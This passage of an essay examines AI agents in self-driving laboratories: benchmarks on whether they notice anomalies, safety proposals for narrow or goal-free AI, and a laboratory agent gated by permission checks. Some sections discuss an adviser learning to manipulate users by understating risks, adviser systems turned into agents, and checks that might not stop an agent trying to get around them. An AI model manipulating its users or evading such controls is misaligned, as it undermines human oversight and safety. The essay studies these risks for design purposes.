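Comparing the agents with a coin toss may make their judgment look worse than it is, because they also very rarely asked to repeat a true result. Suppose 20 of 100 results are false. A coin toss would flag 10 false results and 40 true ones for repeating, so only 20% of its flags would be right. An agent that flags 30% of the false results and 2% of the true ones would flag about six false and two true, so about three-quarters of its flags would be right. The agents may still have been able to tell false results from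 true ones, but needed stronger grounds before asking for a repeat. A laboratory could lower that threshold by making repeats cheap and routine.

The test also records only what the agent did next, so it can't distinguish a conflict the agent never noticed from one it explained away. Its false results contradict published findings, but a real discovery might too. Asking for a repeat is the right response in either case, whereas declaring the result invalid, as in the isolated version, would discard a real discovery.

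### What made agents notice more

Several changes to the prompt, the tools or the settings had measurable effects. The percentages for planted solutions are the share of runs in which gpt-oss-120b used the solution, and those for altered physics are GPT-6-Astra's discovery rates:

| Change | Test | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High reasoning effort instead of low | Planted solutions, Terminal-Bench | 11% | 37% |
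| Instructions to explore and investigate every file | Planted solutions, Terminal-Bench | 23% | 37% |
| A reminder to reflect when the solution appears | Planted solutions, Terminal-Bench | 37% | 53% |
| No dedicated file-editing tool | Planted solutions, SWE-Bench | 11% | 17% |
| A stated task and a clue about the law | Altered physics | 16.7% | 28.6% |
| Permission to build devices | Altered physics | 4.8% | 16.7% |
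| 500 turns instead of 100 | Altered physics | 16.7% | 14.3% |

More thinking and better instructions helped agents notice unexpected results. They did little on AppWorld, where gpt-oss-120b almost never used the solution at any level of effort. In the altered-physics test, the clue produced a gain of only five runs out of 42, about 1.3 standard errors, which is weak evidence that it helped. A laboratory also can't give such a clue when nobody knows what the anomaly will be. Allowing extra turns did not help because GPT-6-Astra stopped after about 40 either way.

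The reminder is the easiest of these to copy. Engländer and colleagues could send it at the right moment because they knew where the solution was. Researchers in a laboratory don't know where the discovery is, but their software can calculate how surprising each reading is. It could prompt the agent to stop and explain any reading outside the surrogate's 95% interval, or any spectrum with a high novelty score.

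Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue for a more basic change. In their view, current agents explore by sampling varied ideas from a fixed model, which isn't the same as being curious. They say a curious agent investigating a new material would keep several competing hypotheses, predict what each experiment would show under each one, run the experiment that best distinguishes between them, and carry the updated hypotheses forward. The predictions don't have to be stored in the language model, so the color-mixing agent partly did this by fitting and refitting its curves. A simple version for any laboratory would be to make the agent write down an expected range for every measurement before the run, which would make it harder for the agent to overlook a blue liquid when it had predicted a colorless one.

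Cui recommends dividing the work, with one agent proposing experiments and another checking results. This should help if the problem is that an agent favors an explanation it has already given, because the checker hasn't given one. But Cui's models did no better than chance when they saw results in isolation, so a checker also needs the raw data, the calibration records and permission to have the experiment repeated.

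Training has been less successful. Engländer and colleagues tried three kinds of fine-tuning meant to make agents respond to unexpected information, but none made the agents use planted solutions more often.

### From simulated tests to real laboratories

In some ways these tests are easier than laboratory work. In the altered-physics rooms, every strange event was a real effect that followed an exact law, and the agent could repeat the experiment in seconds. In a laboratory, most anomalies are faults, repeating an experiment may take a day, and the data may not include the key variable. An agent that doesn't investigate a ball rolling uphill when it could repeat the experiment in seconds is unlikely to use a day of instrument time to investigate a small extra peak in the data.

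In other ways the tests are unfair to agents. A room with no stated purpose gives no hint about what would count as interesting, whereas a laboratory agent knows the aim of the campaign and the expected result of each run. Yang and colleagues also don't report how people do in the same rooms. gpt-oss-120b and the models in InquiTree came out in 2025, so their scores are weaker evidence about current agents than the altered-physics results are. I therefore trust the kinds of failure these tests found more than the percentages.

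An agent doesn't have to be very good to be useful as a first reader of flags. Take the last section's faster laboratory, where one reviewer faces about 100 flags a day and reaches a real discovery about once a week. The outcome with an agent depends on which flags it passes on:

| Real flags passed on | False flags passed on | Time between discoveries reviewed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 10% | About 2 days |
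| 50% | 50% | About 7 days |
| 5% | 10% | About 22 days |

The first agent misses half the discoveries but still triples the number that reach a person. The second can't tell discoveries from faults, so it leaves that number unchanged. The third explains away real effects more readily than faults, because real effects look stranger, and the laboratory would do better without it. An agent's score on a set of computer tasks doesn't show which of these it resembles. To find out, the laboratory would have to plant known effects and known faults among its samples and count how many of each the agent passes on.

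## What is lost and gained by keeping the system narrow

Letting a language-model agent read more widely, inspect the laboratory's logs and software, and run its own follow-up tests would help it interpret odd results, but it would also make the system less narrow. Some AI safety researchers instead recommend domain restriction, which means limiting a system's knowledge, inputs or permitted actions to one technical field. They worry that capable AI systems might pursue goals people didn't intend and be hard to stop. A laboratory that follows this advice gives up some chance of discovery, and how much depends on what it restricts.

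### Restricting tasks, knowledge or goals

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes building advanced AI as a collection of services, each performing a bounded task with limited time, computing power and information. Such a system may still have broad knowledge. Drexler's example is machine translation, which improves with knowledge of sports, history and molecular biology but still only turns one piece of text into another. Developers keep the system focused by penalizing the resources it uses. Because abilities that don't help with the task waste those resources, training tends to remove them.

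*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes STEM AI, a proposal that restricts knowledge instead. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal workings to check that it isn't reasoning about anything else. Most importantly, the model would have little knowledge of human behavior, which should make it less able to trick people. Hubinger has doubts about this because a model limited to technical problems could still create other models that are less limited.

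In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a Scientist AI that would have no goals. They argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and the ability to act, and that removing any one would prevent most ways of losing control. Their system would generate theories to explain data and estimate the probability that a given answer is true. It would not prefer one outcome to another or remember earlier questions. The proposal is a research plan, and its statistical methods have so far been tried only on fairly short theories in particular fields.

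| Proposal | Knowledge | Models of people | Goals | Actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI services | Can be broad | Allowed | One bounded task | Limited to the task |
| STEM AI | Technical subjects only | Excluded | Left open | Solving technical problems |
| Scientist AI | Can be broad | Allowed | None | Giving probabilities |

By these standards, an ordinary optimizer is about as narrow as a system can be, since it works only with numbers and chooses settings within a fixed range. Bengio and colleagues accept that a narrow system with a goal, such as a drug-discovery robot, may be safe enough if its actions stay within its field. King adds that science suits narrow systems because scientific problems are restricted in scope and nature doesn't try to deceive anyone.

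But the pressure that makes a service safe in Drexler's scheme also makes it likely to miss unexpected results. If developers penalize every calculation that doesn't raise the yield, training will remove any tendency to investigate why a liquid turned blue. Another proposal in Hubinger's overview partly avoids this problem by training an agent to halt whenever it meets a situation too unlike those it was trained on. In a laboratory, halting would amount to escalation, and the agent could do it without understanding the result. It would still need input that showed the oddity, so an agent without a camera would not halt when a liquid turned blue.

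### How odd results could erode the restriction

There is an argument that a narrow system cannot interpret anomalies and stay narrow. Suppose the surrogate predicted 50 and the instrument read 90. A full diagnosis has to consider at least four possible sources:

- **The material.** Checking this takes chemistry.
- **The room.** Checking this takes physics and a record of temperature, humidity and so on.
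- **A technician's mistake.** This takes some idea of which steps people do by hand, how they go wrong, and whether anyone would have written it down.
- **The system's own software.** This takes knowledge of how the analysis code works and why the optimizer chose these runs.

The last two are a problem for some of the proposals. STEM AI excludes models of people. Bengio and colleagues recommend leaving the AI out of the questions people ask it, or telling it to assume that it has no effect on the world, so that it doesn't become aware of its own situation. A system that could diagnose any anomaly would therefore lack both safeguards. Drexler's restriction would still hold, because it doesn't depend on limiting what the system knows.

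A system that leaves out a possible cause can greatly overestimate the probability of a discovery. In the earlier example of 100 anomalies, ten were persistent faults, such as a contaminated bottle, which recur as often as real effects do. If a narrow system allows only for real effects and passing faults, it will calculate a 94% probability of a discovery after three successful repeats, when the correct figure is 16.5%.

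However, the system could correct this without broad knowledge by including a category for unidentified persistent causes and giving it a 10% share. It would then reach 16.5% without having to determine whether the cause was a bottle, a sensor or a technician.

With that category included, the method that Bengio and colleagues suggest for choosing experiments works well. It favors the experiment with the largest expected information gain, which is the mutual information between its result and the correct explanation. With the earlier example's rates, the expected gains from repeating the run or using the independent check, in nats, are:

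| Successful repeats so far | Gain from another repeat | Gain from the independent check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.25 |

If the two tests require the same resources, the system will repeat the run twice and then switch to the independent check. This is close to what a careful chemist would do, and the system needs no model of people to do it. But it needs a person to work out which persistent cause is to blame, or to invent a check that isn't on its list.

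### What the documented cases needed

The erosion argument is about what a full diagnosis might need. Here is what actually settled some of the anomalies in this field and in the ozone case:

| Odd result | Cause | What settled it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oil droplets moved slowly in a third campaign | Room temperature | New runs at two known temperatures |
| Perovskite crystals formed at varying rates | Humidity | Adding water on purpose |
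| Two samples in the dye experiment of Liu and colleagues gave no usable data | Probably failed transfers, in steps done by hand | A missing signal from a reference substance |
| A contact-angle search avoided its best region | Its program recorded failures as 180° | An agent reading the program and the results |
| A satellite and a ground station disagreed about ozone | Someone at the station measured at the wrong wavelengths | New data from the station a year later |

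The droplet and perovskite cases are the clearest evidence against the argument. Temperature and humidity were outside the search space, but they are ordinary physical science, so a system that knew nothing about people could still have investigated them. In the dye experiment, people probably made the mistakes, but the evidence was chemical. Every sample should have contained the reference substance, so its absence pointed to a bad transfer, no matter who made it.

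Finding the problem in the contact-angle case required knowledge of the laboratory's own software, but the agent that found it was examining a program separate from itself. This suggests keeping the interpreter separate from the optimizer. The interpreter can then inspect the optimizer's code without having to reason about itself, and a person or a different model can check the interpreter.

Logging more conditions would have helped, but probably wouldn't have been enough by itself. Suppose the droplet laboratory had logged 50 conditions, each roughly constant within a campaign. With three campaigns, an irrelevant condition has a two-in-three chance of having its highest or lowest value in the campaign with the unusual results, so about 33 of the 50 would look suspicious. A person or program would still need enough knowledge of physics to rank temperature near the top of the list, and would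 then have to test it.

These cases are also a biased sample, because they include only problems that people solved and wrote up. The investigators brought everyday knowledge of rooms, colleagues and equipment without having to list it. That knowledge didn't always help. The NASA team delayed its ozone result partly because it trusted the South Pole station.

Some anomalies probably require an understanding of people, since a technician might fill in a log from memory at the end of the week or hide a mistake. King's claim that nature is honest doesn't extend to a laboratory's records. Even so, a narrow system could report that the log doesn't fit the physical evidence and leave a manager to find out why. The documented cases therefore give little reason to think that interpreting anomalies requires a general agent, though they do support giving the interpreter more than the objective.

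### Broad knowledge with limited authority

Drexler's translation example separates how much a system knows from what it is allowed to do, which people tend to conflate when they call a system "narrow". The laboratory agent that Liu and colleagues described in November 2026 shows this difference in practice. It could search the scientific literature and the web, read the project's records, analyze raw measurements and write code. But it could measure only the 28 samples that people had prepared, using one approved method, a fixed volume and a limited number of measurements.

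The agent had no direct connection to the instrument. Each request went through a series of checks:

1. Software on the laboratory's server confirmed that the researcher had switched on agent control, that nobody had pressed the emergency stop, and that the request fitted the approved limits.
2. A database service confirmed that the sample existed and belonged to the project, and created a record for the measurement.
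3. A program on the instrument's own computer confirmed that the method was approved, that the instrument was free and that its queue had room.
4. The system then watched for a failed start.

The agent could not approve a campaign, delete records or edit the log of its own actions. It made 465 tool calls during the physical campaign, and the checks refused or deferred 12 requests. Three were identical repeats of an earlier call, three were for samples already in the queue, and two came while another session was using the instrument. Two were attempts to start a campaign that already existed, one came when the queue was full, and one came before the researcher had switched on agent control. These are good evidence that the checks catch ordinary slips, but not that they would stop an agent that tries to get around them.

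The agent's broad knowledge helped it interpret the results. In the samples with the weakest product signals, the proportions of carbon isotopes didn't fit the dye, which has 14 carbon atoms, and pointed to a carbon-rich impurity that left the instrument's column at the same time. The agent therefore reported the amounts of dye in those samples as upper limits. An optimizer that received only the signal would have counted some of the impurity as product. Recognizing the problem required knowledge of chemistry but no extra authority. The agent would have needed permission to make more of the impurity and study it.

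The boundary also had gaps. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for every sample to be measured and raised the limit from 20 measurements to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went straight into the database, skipping the approval step. This did no harm, and the campaign used only 20 measurements, but a limit that people can change outside the approval system is weaker than it looks. The checks also didn't assess chemical hazards, so a dangerous measurement within the approved limits would have passed.

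Apart from any safety benefit, limiting an agent's authority makes anomalies easier to diagnose. An agent that can change the settings, the analysis code and the logs is a possible cause of every odd result. If it can only choose from a list of samples and can't edit the record of its choices, a person can rule it out in a few minutes.

A system that only gives advice can still affect what happens, because people may follow the advice. Drexler points out that an adviser trained to produce results might learn to manipulate its users, for example by understating risks. The suggested remedy is to score each piece of advice on what would happen if people followed it, so that persuading them doesn't raise the score. A laboratory could score a suggested test on how well it would distinguish between the explanations, whether or not the chemist runs it.

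The larger problem is that people can turn an adviser into an agent. Bengio and colleagues warn that this would happen if someone repeatedly asked a Scientist AI how to reach a goal, carried out its answers and fed back the results. A self-driving laboratory works in almost the same way. In the research cycle they propose, people run the experiments. If robots run every suggestion automatically, the adviser's lack of goals no longer offers much protection, and safety depends on checks like the ones above.

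### Four ways to build the laboratory

A laboratory that wants to optimize something and also notice surprises has roughly four options:

| Design | Likely to catch | Likely to miss | Main cost | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimizer alone | Results that improve the objective | Anything the objective leaves out | Very little | Faults that nobody notices |
| Optimizer with human reviewers | Flagged results that an expert recognizes | Most flags, if the laboratory is fast | Experts' time | Tired reviewers dismissing real effects |
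| Optimizer with a language model that reads but can't act | Odd features in spectra, photographs and logs | Effects it explains away or that fade before anyone tests them | Computing, and some experts' time | Misleading advice and misuse of its knowledge |
| General agent running the laboratory | The same, plus effects that need an immediate test | Effects it doesn't notice or explains away | Computing and extensive safeguards | Harmful or unauthorized actions |

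A DNA design might kill a bacterial culture because it codes for an antibiotic. The optimizer alone would record a zero and go on to the next design. Human reviewers would catch the anomaly if the software flagged the collapse in biomass and they had time to review it. A language model could read the biomass log for every failed culture, suggest an antibiotic as one explanation, and propose growing a culture with the design beside an ordinary one. A general agent could run that test immediately.

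The model might not think of the antibiotic, since agents in tests have often overlooked useful information. Giving it more authority wouldn't help, because permission to run experiments is useful only after the agent has noticed something. So the general agent's advantage over the reader is speed.

To illustrate the value of this speed with invented numbers, suppose the model identifies ten real effects a year, two of which would fade before a person could approve a test. If catching each of those two is worth 200 hours of laboratory time, letting the agent act alone gains 400 hours a year. But if it also raises the yearly chance of an accident that closes the laboratory for 2,000 hours by 20 percentage points, the expected loss is 400 hours a year, which cancels the gain.

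The general agent looks less attractive when compared with a narrow system that can take a few harmless actions the laboratory has approved in advance, such as repeating a measurement, running a reference sample, taking a photograph or cooling a flask. If these actions saved nine-tenths of the fading effects, full authority would add only 40 hours a year, and an extra accident risk of 2 percentage points would cancel that out. This estimate still leaves out injuries and the wider loss of control that is a concern in the safety proposals.

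The third design with a short list of approved actions therefore seems the best choice for most laboratories that care about surprises. This conclusion could change, since it rests partly on a single physical campaign with one instrument and one reaction. The case for the design would be weaker if many important effects lasted only minutes, or if experts took days to answer messages.

### Estimating what a narrow system misses

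Researchers can't count the discoveries a narrow system misses, so they have to estimate the loss indirectly. They could use several proxies, which measure different things.

The hidden-vial test described two sections ago would be more informative if the laboratory planted several kinds of anomaly. It might prepare 20 vials with an unexpectedly high yield, 20 with an ordinary yield but a strange color, and 20 with no yield but a useful by-product. An optimizer alone should respond only to the first 20. Running all four designs on the same vials would show what each extra layer adds.

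The same method could test the erosion argument directly. Someone could swap two labels or skip a washing step, then compare a model that sees only physical records with one that also sees staff notes and schedules. If both find the cause equally often, knowledge of people adds little.

**Two independent searches.** Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. A laboratory can do the same with an archive of old results. If one search finds $n_1$ verified effects, another finds $n_2$, and $m$ appear in both, the estimated total is

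$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose the laboratory's software finds 12 effects, a team that hasn't seen its list finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The estimated total is 20 effects, of which the software missed 8 and both missed 4. The method assumes the searches are independent. If the software and the team overlook the same kinds of effect, the true total will be higher, so it makes sense to choose a team with a different background.

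A laboratory can also later reread a random sample of stored runs with better tools, but a sample with no missed effects doesn't rule out many in the full archive. If an expert rereads 1,000 runs and finds nothing, the rate of missed effects is probably below 0.3%, with 95% confidence. In an archive of 100,000 runs, that still allows for up to 300 runs with missed effects.

When another group reports a new effect, the laboratory can check whether its own records already contained it. The near misses with pulsars were found in much the same way. This method uses real discoveries instead of invented ones, but it is slow and leaves out effects that everyone has missed.

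None of these methods covers experiments that the laboratory never ran or signals that its instruments can't detect. To estimate what it misses, the laboratory would have to run some experiments outside the search space, or send some ordinary-looking samples to another laboratory with different instruments. If a few dozen of these tests turn up something interesting, the search space or the set of instruments is probably too narrow. Finding nothing would be only weak evidence that they are broad enough, because exceptional results are rare everywhere.

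### When the goal is only to optimize

One argument for keeping the system narrow is that many laboratories don't want surprises. The team that grew gallium oxide films wanted less disorder in the material, and its optimizer achieved that. King distinguishes self-driving laboratories, which mainly optimize or explore a defined set of experiments, from AI Scientists, which also form and revise hypotheses. On this view, it makes little sense to criticize an optimizer for failing to discover penicillin, because it wasn't built to make that kind of discovery. Hubinger similarly suggests that if people want advanced AI mainly for benefits such as curing disease, STEM AI, which is confined to technical problems, might be a perfectly good substitute for a general system.

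A narrow system suits some work. A factory adjusting an approved process needs to make the same product every day, so an unexplained by-product is a reason to go back to the old settings. Cost is also a reason not to give every laboratory a general agent, since most would pay for abilities they rarely use.

Even a team that cares only about its objective shouldn't ignore anomalies, because reliable optimization depends on noticing some of them, as the contact-angle search showed. The team needs a way to tell faults from bad settings, and the same checks will sometimes turn up a real effect.

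Goals also change after a result comes in. Plunkett was not trying to make a plastic when he found the white powder at DuPont, and under a strict measure of success the powder would have counted as lost gas.

Even a laboratory with a narrow optimizer can easily store enough data to allow for such a change. If it runs 10,000 experiments a day and stores 1,000 numbers from each spectrum at four bytes each, it adds 40 megabytes a day, or about 15 gigabytes a year. A two-megabyte photograph of every flask brings the total to a little over seven terabytes a year, which fits on a single hard drive. The samples are harder to keep, so the laboratory would have to choose which ones to save while they are still fresh.
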